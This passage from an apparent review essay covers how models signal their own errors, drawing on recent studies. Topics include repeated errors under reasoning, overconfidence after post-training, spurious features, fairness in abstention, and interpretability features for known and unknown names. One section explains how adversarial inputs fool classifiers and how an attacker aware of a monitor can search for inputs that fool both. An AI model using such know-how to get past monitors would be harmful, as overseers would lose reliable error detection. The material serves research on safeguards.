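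An error that a model repeats in every run may not be permanent. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes tests in which models applied eligibility rules with nested exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected one eligible applicant, a 59-year-old veteran, in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 got the case right every time. About six weeks later, several of the results with leading models no longer held. Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules had risen from 89.7% to 98.5% under the same model name. Repeated sampling on one day therefore shows only how the current version behaves.

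### Reasoning and repeated errors

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026), Althoubi tested whether reasoning itself makes a model repeat its mistakes. Althoubi compared each Qwen3 model's answers with and without a written chain of reasoning, using the same weights for both. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show whether the reasoning is responsible, because the two usually differ in training and size as well.

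The study measures how often a model's wrong answers coincide. Suppose that *n* of the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, and that *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*. The collision index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

C is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random without replacement, are the same. If five answers are wrong and split four to one, C = (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. C would be 1 if all five were the same and 0 if all five were different.

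Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem in three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For problems with at least two wrong answers, the average index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
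| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

If reasoning made no difference, ten increases out of ten would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the ten comparisons involve only two models and four of the differences were too uncertain to be convincing individually. A more serious concern is that a reasoning model fails only on harder problems, which might lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly with or without reasoning. But when Althoubi kept only the problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to count.

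Reasoning also prevents many errors. Across the ten comparisons, the average share of problems answered wrong more than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. For deferral, the number of repeated errors matters more than their share. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. Two wrong answers drawn from each of these problems would match on about 44 problems without reasoning (117 × 0.379) and on about 13 with it (25 × 0.509). On GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives a much smaller drop, from about 88 to 77.

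Reasoning leaves fewer confident errors but makes the remaining ones harder to catch by resampling. Agreement among sampled answers became a slightly worse guide to correctness, though still a useful one. Its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 without reasoning and from 0.81 to 0.94 with it.

One formula combined six signals, including the probability that the model assigned to its final answer. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability counted in favour of the answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer before the model states it, so the probability reflects how firmly the reasoning settled it. The larger model did not show this reversal, so it may not be general.

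### Post-training and confident errors

Another possible cause is post-training, in which developers take a base model that has only learned to predict text and train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in an answer. The base models made between 38 and 104 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95, while the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

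These multiples are a little misleading, because post-training made correct answers more confident as well. With a threshold of 0.95, the base version of Qwen3-8B would answer 9% of the questions and get 2.6% of those wrong. The post-trained version would answer 31% and get 25.6% of those wrong. A stricter threshold might reverse some of this increase in the error rate, if the wrong answers were still less confident than the correct ones.

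Other results suggest that changing the threshold would not be enough. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones. The chat format caused some, but not all, of the increase in confident errors. Three post-trained models given the same bare prompts as their base versions still made 4.1, 6.0 and 13.7 times as many.

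Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant. Its slope is

dL/dΔ = −βσ(−βΔ),

which is negative for every finite Δ. However wide the gap already is, training can always lower the loss by widening it further. This is true even if the model has no knowledge that could tell it which answer is correct, so it may learn to sound certain without learning the fact.

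They tried limiting the gap, more tightly where the original model was less certain. After eight passes through the training data, a Mistral model with the limit made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 without it. After a single pass the reduction was only 2.4%, so the benefit in ordinary training may be small. Huang and colleagues also tested five methods applied after training, including resampling and asking the model to correct itself. None could remove more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping 97% of the correct answers.

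Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, are more optimistic. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label in classification tasks and, in other tasks, as the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. Over seven tasks, this gave average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 for five post-trained open models. Further training on correct examples raised the average for Qwen3-4B from 0.81 to 0.88, while reinforcement learning and preference optimisation made its confidence less reliable. This suggests that developers can restore some of the reliability lost in post-training. However, the training examples came from the same seven tasks, so the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

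### Mistakes in the middle of a solution

A model that works through a problem in steps has many chances to notice an error before it answers. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether four open models noticed their errors on mathematics problems. After each step, the model had to state its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5, with access to the correct solutions, to find the first mistake in each attempt, which gave 2,017 attempts with a known error.

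The models' confidence hardly dropped when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama-3.1-8B lowered its confidence by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three did so at fewer than 2% of their errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated wrong from right with an AUROC of at most 0.56.

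Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. All four models corrected themselves more often with 10%, even though the lower number didn't identify the error.

| Model | Correct final answer after "95%" | Correct final answer after "10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% |
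| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% |

Instructing Phi-4 to re-examine earlier steps when its confidence was below 50% raised its success rate to 38.5%. The models could thus make some use of doubt, but they didn't produce it at the right moments.

Doubt in the wrong place did harm. When Theron inserted the 10% figure after a correct step, Llama's success rate fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. Whether an outside monitor helps therefore depends on how often its warnings are right. If a justified warning raises the success rate by *g* and a false alarm lowers it by *h*, the monitor helps only if the share of justified warnings exceeds

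h / (g + h).

For Llama, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For Qwen, which lost less from false alarms, it is about 36%.

The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. It tested only the confidence models wrote down, and a probe might have found a warning in their internal states. None of the four models is a recent reasoning model trained to backtrack, and Theron chose problems that each model solved only some of the time. Still, the models were able to solve these problems, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they missed their mistakes.

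### Cases where self-assessment works

Stated confidence can work much better on finished answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. After one disputed question was discarded, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement between the answer and three more samples.

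The two models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. The results also depended on how the researchers phrased the request. When they reworded it for the same answers, between 4% and 9% of the confidence scores crossed a threshold of 0.8. Still, this is evidence against the idea that self-assessment must fail whenever resampling does. Four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's recurred in all three extra samples, yet stated confidence ranked the errors well overall.

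Meyer and colleagues also found that four of DeepSeek's apparent errors and three of Claude's were correct answers that the automatic scoring had rejected. A correct answer with a wrong label looks like a confident error. Studies that don't check their labels by hand may therefore exaggerate the problem, especially for strong models that make few real mistakes.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) reports the reverse ranking in Apple's on-device language model, which has about three billion parameters. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions and had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, while the best signals that needed less computation reached 0.56 and 0.68. Deferring when samples disagreed raised the accuracy of accepted answers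 from 43% to 83%, but it lowered coverage and required more computation.

The two results may be compatible. Tan and colleagues found that small models make many inconsistent errors, which resampling can catch, while resampling misses a higher share of larger models' errors. A small model may also be worse at putting its uncertainty into words. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies covered only three models, but it suggests that engineers shouldn't choose a signal for a strong model based on tests of a weak one.

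How much self-assessment helps also depends on the kind of question. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had models judge answers they had just chosen in two multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's self-judgments had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the average probability of the words in the answer. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the improvement was only from 0.59 to 0.67, and for two of the other four models, self-judgments scored well below average probability.

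The sceptics would expect this pattern, although part of the large gain on ARC may come from how Phalod selected the answers. Phalod took the option with the highest average word probability as each model's answer, rather than having the model write one. If asked, the model might sometimes have readily rejected that option.

### Checking answers against evidence

If the sceptics are right about even a minority of errors, questioning the model further will not find them all. Someone has to check the answer against evidence that does not depend on the model's mistake or its confidence. For example, an engineer can run a program the model wrote, look up the capital of Australia, or put a proof through a proof checker.

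Such checks take time, so one option is to use the model's confidence to decide which answers need them. Xie and colleagues tried this with trivia questions, fetching relevant documents only when the model's confidence was low. With 58% of the look-ups, they got 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy. This works well for raising average accuracy, but the remaining errors include those where the model's confidence was too high to trigger a look-up.

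With the post-trained Qwen3-8B, a person who checked every answer with a confidence below 0.95 would check 69% of the answers and find 87% of the errors, but miss the other 1,768. Checking a random 5% of the confident answers, about 345 of them, would turn up roughly 88 errors. This would leave most of the 1,768 errors in place, but it would reveal that about a quarter of the confident answers were wrong, which the model's confidence would not have suggested. Where a single error could do serious harm, engineers would have to check every answer, however confident the model is.

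Evidence can also mislead. A web page may contain the same misconception the model learned in training, and the model may misread a good source. For forecasts and many medical or legal judgements, there may be no decisive evidence to look up at the time.

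## Spurious features and adversarial inputs

Defenders and critics of novelty checks disagree first about whether anything in an input shows that a model will get it wrong. Spurious features and adversarial inputs are good test cases because both lead to confident errors on inputs that look ordinary.

### Birds on water and land

The standard example of a spurious feature is the background in the Waterbirds dataset. The dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land, and a classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). A classifier that looked only at the background would be right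 on 95% of these images.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a network can confidently label most of the training pictures by their background, those pictures contribute almost nothing to the training signal, so training does little to make the network learn about birds. The network then memorises the few pictures that don't fit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that, when spurious correlations were strong, some classifiers were almost always right on the common combinations in testing and almost always wrong on the rare ones, although classifiers had often labelled the rare training images perfectly.

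In a milder hypothetical case, a bird classifier sorts 10,000 new pictures and the system defers whenever softmax confidence is below 0.9. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Pictures | Wrong | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7,000 | 70 (1%) | 6,620 | 20 (0.3%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 2,500 | 50 (2%) | 2,315 | 15 (0.6%) |
| Landbirds on water | 400 | 80 (20%) | 250 | 50 (20%) |
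| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 240 (2.4%) | 9,245 | 115 (1.2%) |

One of the 30 accepted errors in the fourth row is a picture of a duck on a forest path. A novelty check has little reason to flag it, because the training data contain many forests, many ducks and a few ducks in forests. The background also fills most of the frame, so the picture closely resembles thousands of training pictures of landbirds. The classifier detects the forest and labels the picture "landbird" with a confidence of 0.97, so the picture passes the confidence threshold too.

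A stricter novelty check could reject rare combinations, such as a duck in a forest, but it would also reject many harmless pictures. Ordinary pictures are full of rare combinations, such as a gull with a ringed leg or a sparrow at dusk. To reject only the harmful ones, someone would have to know that the pairing of bird and background is the one that matters.

The threshold halves the overall error rate, but the error rate for waterbirds on land rises from 40% to 50%. This can happen because the classifier labels a duck in a forest correctly only when the evidence from the bird outweighs the conflicting evidence from the trees, so its correct answers in this group tend to have low confidence. When it uses only the trees, it gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

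### Abstention and unequal error rates

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that real classifiers behave in much the same way. They trained standard networks on five datasets with known spurious features, including Waterbirds, and gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy did much less well.

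The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, and accuracy on the worst group fell as the system deferred more. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious feature is a negation word. Deferring on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the other three datasets, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

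Some of the widening could come from the groups' different starting error rates. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each system with a hypothetical one that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the invented bird example, the threshold keeps 93.5% of all right answers and 47.9% of all wrong ones. Applying those shares to waterbirds on land leaves about 56 right answers and 19 wrong ones, an error rate of about 25%, compared with 50% under the actual threshold. On all five real datasets, the worst group did worse than it would have under random selection.

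They also worked out when a threshold makes a group worse off. Define the margin of an answer as its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, where confidence is half the log-odds of the chosen label, ½ ln[p / (1 − p)]. If F(t) is the share of a group's answers with a margin of at most t, the accuracy of the answers accepted at threshold τ is

A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

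Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves centred on 0.5 and −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without deferral, the groups have accuracies of 69% and 31%. With a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a softmax confidence of 0.88, the accuracies are 82% and 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below. If the distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors, accuracy can fall even in a group that starts above 50%.

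In one of the five datasets, the task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid with a tube, so a network can learn to detect tubes and other devices instead of fluid. It then tends to miss effusions in patients without a device, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated. Their X-rays made up 5,467 of the 112,100 training examples. For these patients, deferring by confidence did worse than the random comparison at every threshold. Jones and colleagues had selected the X-rays so that device and diagnosis matched in 90% of training cases, so the experiment shows how this failure can happen but does not measure how often hospital systems fail.

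More recent papers mostly repeat this warning and propose responses to it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that abstention can also widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends breaking results down by group and auditing confidence scores for spurious correlations. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) would abstain only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction, and would otherwise make predictions for small groups that are consistent with those for the larger groups they belong to. This approach might still misclassify the duck, because most birds on land are landbirds.

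The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy also persists. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, a standard network scored 93.6% on Waterbirds overall and 74.9% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text, scored 86.5% and 70.6% despite instructions to ignore the background. Some of Qwen3-VL's gap may come from birds that are hard to classify against any background.

Self-assessment can still help if networks are trained differently. Jones and colleagues also trained networks to minimise error on the worst-performing group. These networks had similar accuracy across groups, and deferring by confidence then improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset. But this training requires group labels, so someone must know the spurious feature beforehand.

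### Novelty detectors that inherit the shortcut

Novelty detectors that use a classifier's outputs can inherit its reliance on spurious features, which makes them less effective even on inputs that really are novel. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested bird classifiers on landscapes without birds. They labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds.

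They then varied how often bird and background matched in training, and set the energy score's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary pictures. When the background carried no information about the bird, the detector accepted 60% of the empty scenes. When bird and background matched in 90% of training pictures, it accepted 74%. These figures varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the rise is suggestive at best. But the detector also got worse at rejecting unrelated images, and the share of house-number photographs it accepted rose from 15% to 44%.

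Detectors that use the network's features did better, though mainly on easy cases such as unrelated images. With a 70% match, the Mahalanobis method accepted under 1% of unrelated images, compared with 48% for softmax confidence. It accepted 69% of empty scenes, compared with 75% for softmax confidence.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report more encouraging results on Waterbirds. Softmax confidence separated empty scenes from bird pictures with an AUROC of only 0.62, but a nearest-neighbour score on the features of a larger network reached 0.99. Fine-tuning the network on the bird pictures generally made detection worse, which is consistent with the argument of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The improvement did not extend to every dataset. When the task was classifying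 hair colour and the novel inputs were bald men, the best of 12 methods reached 0.62.

The paper's own method, SPROD, was the best on average across five datasets. It represents each class by the average features of its training images, then finds the training images those averages misclassify. It gives the misclassified images, such as waterbirds on land, separate averages. It then reassigns each training image to the nearest average in its class, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest of all the averages.

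A novelty detector should accept a duck in a forest, because the duck is an ordinary member of a known class. But a better detector will accept it more readily, and so won't catch the error if the label still comes from a classifier that relies on the background.

### Writing a check for a known feature

Even if the engineers discover that the bird classifier relies on the background, a check that uses only the background won't help much. In the invented example, the classifier labels 6,970 pictures taken on land as "landbird", and only 40 of those show waterbirds. All 6,970 have the same kind of background, so the check must also use features of the bird to distinguish the 40 errors from the rest.

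One possible check recognises the bird and the background separately and defers if that combination is rare in the training data. If it recognised both perfectly, it would defer on 500 of the 10,000 pictures and catch 120 of the 240 errors. The error rate among accepted pictures would be 1.3%, about the same as with the confidence threshold, but the system would defer on 5% of pictures instead of 7.5% and would no longer accept any pictures from the two rare groups. This check passes the swap test, so it is world-directed.

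An even simpler check would work for the X-rays. The system could send every scan without a visible device to a radiologist, although that might leave the radiologist with most of the work.

The input does contain a usable sign of failure, but the engineers knew which sign to check for only because they had studied where this classifier went wrong. The same check would mostly reject correct answers from a classifier that had learned to ignore backgrounds.

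Engineers sometimes know of a problem without studying a particular model. They know that cameras struggle in the dark, for example, though few people would guess that a network detects lung fluid by looking for tubes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on photographs with six kinds of realistic damage. The probability a model assigned to its answer detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the confidence it stated in words was close to useless. On severely underexposed photographs, accuracy collapsed but neither signal changed. A simple check for dark images would have caught those failures, and the paper recommends using one alongside the model's probabilities.

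### Finding the misleading feature from recorded errors

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, show how an outside assessor can find such a feature in three steps. Their main example is a network that labels faces as old or young. They chose training photographs that over-represented older men and younger women, which encouraged the network to judge age by gender.

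1. Run the network on labelled photographs that it did not see in training, and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Convert each photograph into a list of numbers with CLIP, a separate model that represents images and captions in the same space.
3. For each class, find the flat boundary in that space that best separates the network's errors from its correct answers.

The direction perpendicular to the boundary points towards the network's typical errors. Because CLIP also represents text, researchers can find the captions furthest in that direction to see what the errors have in common. For the "old" class, the photographs furthest on the error side showed women.

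Older women and younger men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the photographs the assessor flagged as errors. Ranking photographs by the network's own confidence picked out these groups less consistently. The assessor also did worse with the network's own features than with CLIP's. Jain and colleagues suggest that a network that has memorised the few older women in its training set may represent them very differently from older women it has never seen.

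This is the best direct evidence for an outside assessor for spurious features, but it doesn't show that one would defer well. Jain and colleagues measured how many flagged photographs came from the difficult groups, not how many errors the assessor caught. The recorded errors came from a set with equal numbers of each age and gender, which engineers who don't yet know the spurious feature would not think to collect, although the researchers also tried unbalanced sets.

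A more serious problem is that the method sorts photographs by their true class, which a deployed system doesn't know. Among photographs the network labels "young", it is wrong about the older women and right about the younger ones. Gender can't separate these two groups, so an assessor that decides when to defer would have to judge age better than the network does. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to find a network's flaws than as a way to monitor it in use.

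*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second image encoder to measure how similar each image is to the average of 16 training images of the predicted class, then adds that similarity to the model's confidence. How well this works for the duck depends largely on whether the second encoder responds mainly to the bird or to the trees, because most of the 16 landbirds would be on land too. CANARY, which measures how unusual an image is for its predicted class, has the same weakness.

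*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) names spurious correlations as one reason why networks are overconfident when wrong, so it also measures the model's confidence in visual details of each class, such as a flat bill for a duck. *FailSAE* (2026) looks for directions in the model's internal activations that indicate errors, without a hand-made list of such details. Methods like these could let self-assessment use evidence about the bird that the final confidence leaves out, if the model has represented the bird at all.

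Once engineers know which spurious feature a classifier relies on, repairing the classifier may be better than deferring. Roder and Schweighofer, who knew from the start that backgrounds were the problem, marked the birds in 287 training pictures, trained a small network to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest, and retrained the classifier on birds pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. When they removed every rare combination from the original training pictures, so that bird and background always matched, standard training scored 33% on the worst group and their method scored 92%.

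### Alterations within the range of natural data

Adversarial inputs come from a deliberate search for the model's errors, whereas nobody chose the forest behind the duck to make the classifier fail.

Whether a novelty check can detect such an input depends on how the input differs from natural data. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy only a very small part of the space of possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold. Making a letter bolder or more slanted keeps the image on the manifold, but adding a faint pattern of speckles moves it off, even if a person can't see the difference.

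Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied both kinds of alteration. One of their datasets consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program randomly shifted, sheared, resized and rotated. Because they knew the program, they could calculate how far any altered image was from the nearest image the program could have produced. Standard adversarial images lay clearly outside this natural range. The nearest natural image was almost always the original, so nearly the whole alteration pointed away from natural data.

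They also found adversarial images within the range. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of the original image and p(y | x̃) the true probability of that label given the altered image x̃. The altered image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

The classifier must get the altered image wrong, and the original label must still be the most likely one. The second condition excludes alterations that really turn a 5 into a 6. Typical alterations changed the thickness of a stroke or removed the tail of a handwritten 8.

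Novelty checks fail on these images, and a better design can't fix this. Suppose an attacker finds an unusually bold A that a network misreads. The font program could have produced the same image without any attacker involved. A world-directed check receives identical pixels in both cases, so it must give both the same score and can't reject the adversarial A without rejecting the natural one. A strict check might reject both if the letter is bold enough to be rare, but it would then be rejecting ordinary data, and an attacker could look for errors among more typical letters.

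Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples, which stay within the natural range of the data, are generalisation errors, or ordinary mistakes on new data. Their experiments support this. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, classifiers made fewer ordinary errors and became harder to fool within the natural range. They became almost no harder to fool with alterations that left that range. The link was weaker for photographs of clothing, where the researchers had to approximate the natural range with an image generator. Some altered faces also did not look realistic.

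### Detecting and classifying altered inputs

A novelty check could in principle catch alterations that do leave the natural range, and many researchers have assumed that detecting such inputs is easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the advantage is limited.

A classifier that can reject inputs is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn a classifier with this property into one that never rejects and is robust on x up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows.

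1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose that ε is 8 and that someone has altered x by at most 4. The search must succeed, because x itself lies within 4 of x̂ and the original system accepts it. Any other image x′ that the search finds is also within 4 of x̂, so

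d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4 + 4 = 8.

The original system is robust up to 8, so it cannot have accepted x′ with a wrong label. The new classifier is therefore right whichever image it finds. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in the second step would take far too long for a real network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. It also doesn't prove that detection is impossible or that detectors are useless against small alterations. It requires a proper measure of distance, which rules out some alterations, such as a sticker measured by how many pixels it covers.

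The theorem is most useful for judging claims about detectors, because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr knows of no way to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time alone, and existing evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits their robustness. A very robust detector would therefore imply a surprising advance in classification.

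Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector, for example, reportedly handled alterations of size 2.9 on at least 75% of CIFAR-10 images. That implies a classifier able to handle alterations of size 1.45 on 75% of images, but the best real one did so on only 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and detectors have often failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

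Among systems with mathematically guaranteed robustness, the ability to reject inputs about doubles the size of the alterations a system can handle. One classifier had a guarantee for 39% of images against alterations up to a given size, and one detector, which can reject inputs, had a guarantee for 37% against alterations up to twice that size.

### Monitors against a deliberate opponent

Tramèr's theorem applies to any system that maps an input to a label or a rejection, whether the rejection comes from a novelty check, the model's own confidence, a probe or an outside assessor. If such a system offers strong protection against small alterations to the input, an equally strong classifier must also exist.

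On present evidence, neither self-assessment nor an outside assessor is clearly better at handling inputs altered beyond the natural range. Softmax confidence is at a disadvantage because adversarial inputs are usually designed to produce confident errors. An outside assessor can learn from recorded attacks, but an attacker who knows about the assessor can look for inputs that fool both it and the classifier. According to Tramèr, training the classifier itself on adversarial inputs was the only defence to have held up over time among those without a guarantee.

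Adversarial inputs within the natural range are ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong and that someone has selected for that reason. The monitor that best predicts a model's ordinary errors should therefore also catch the most of these inputs, as long as the attacker doesn't take the monitor into account. If the attacker does, the monitor's average performance matters much less, because the attacker may need only one error that the monitor misses. For example, if a model gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong and a monitor catches four-fifths of those errors, it still misses 100 errors in every 10,000 inputs.

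A safeguard can avoid this problem if it uses evidence that the attacker cannot alter. For example, changing only the camera image would not affect the laser check on the robot that Ferreira and colleagues describe. That check works because the laser measures the distance to an obstacle, which is what matters for safety, but many tasks have no such second measurement.

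## Questions that look familiar but that the model cannot answer

A question about where LeBron James was born and the same question about a lower-league player differ only in the name. A novelty check based on wording will probably accept both. To defer on the second question, a system needs some sign that the model has no facts about that player.

Before a language model starts its answer, its internal activations usually differ depending on whether it recognises the name in the question. This supports the case for self-assessment, because the question's wording alone would not provide that evidence. But a model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer, and the same signal then counts in favour of answering.

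### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

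To compare what happened inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many are active only on one recognisable kind of text. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

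A score near 1 marks a known-name feature, and a score near −1 marks an unknown-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its worst result across the four kinds of name, so one that worked for songs but not for cities would rank low. The top-ranked features could react to a single changed word. The known-name feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature was active on the non-existent *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

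The researchers then added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of the two-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction had a smaller effect overall, but it made the model fabricate an answer about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it had previously declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter model and in a Llama model.

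The features also affect whether the model retrieves facts. Attention heads, a component of the model, copy information from the name to the position where the model writes its answer. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names.

The model's answers about its own knowledge were less reliable than the features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it tended to answer "yes" even for names it didn't know.

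### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, has similar features, and researchers have traced how they combine to produce an answer or a refusal.

1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. When a name appears, "unfamiliar name" features strengthen that push. These are also active unless something suppresses them.
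3. If the model recognises the name, features for that person activate "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, other features determine the answer.

Haiku answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it can't find such a person when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

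None of these steps tests whether the model has the particular fact. A model that recognises a name usually knows something about the person, so recognition is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails when the model lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

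This account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The Karpathy error is also a single case, so it shows how such errors can arise but not how common they are.

### Errors driven by association

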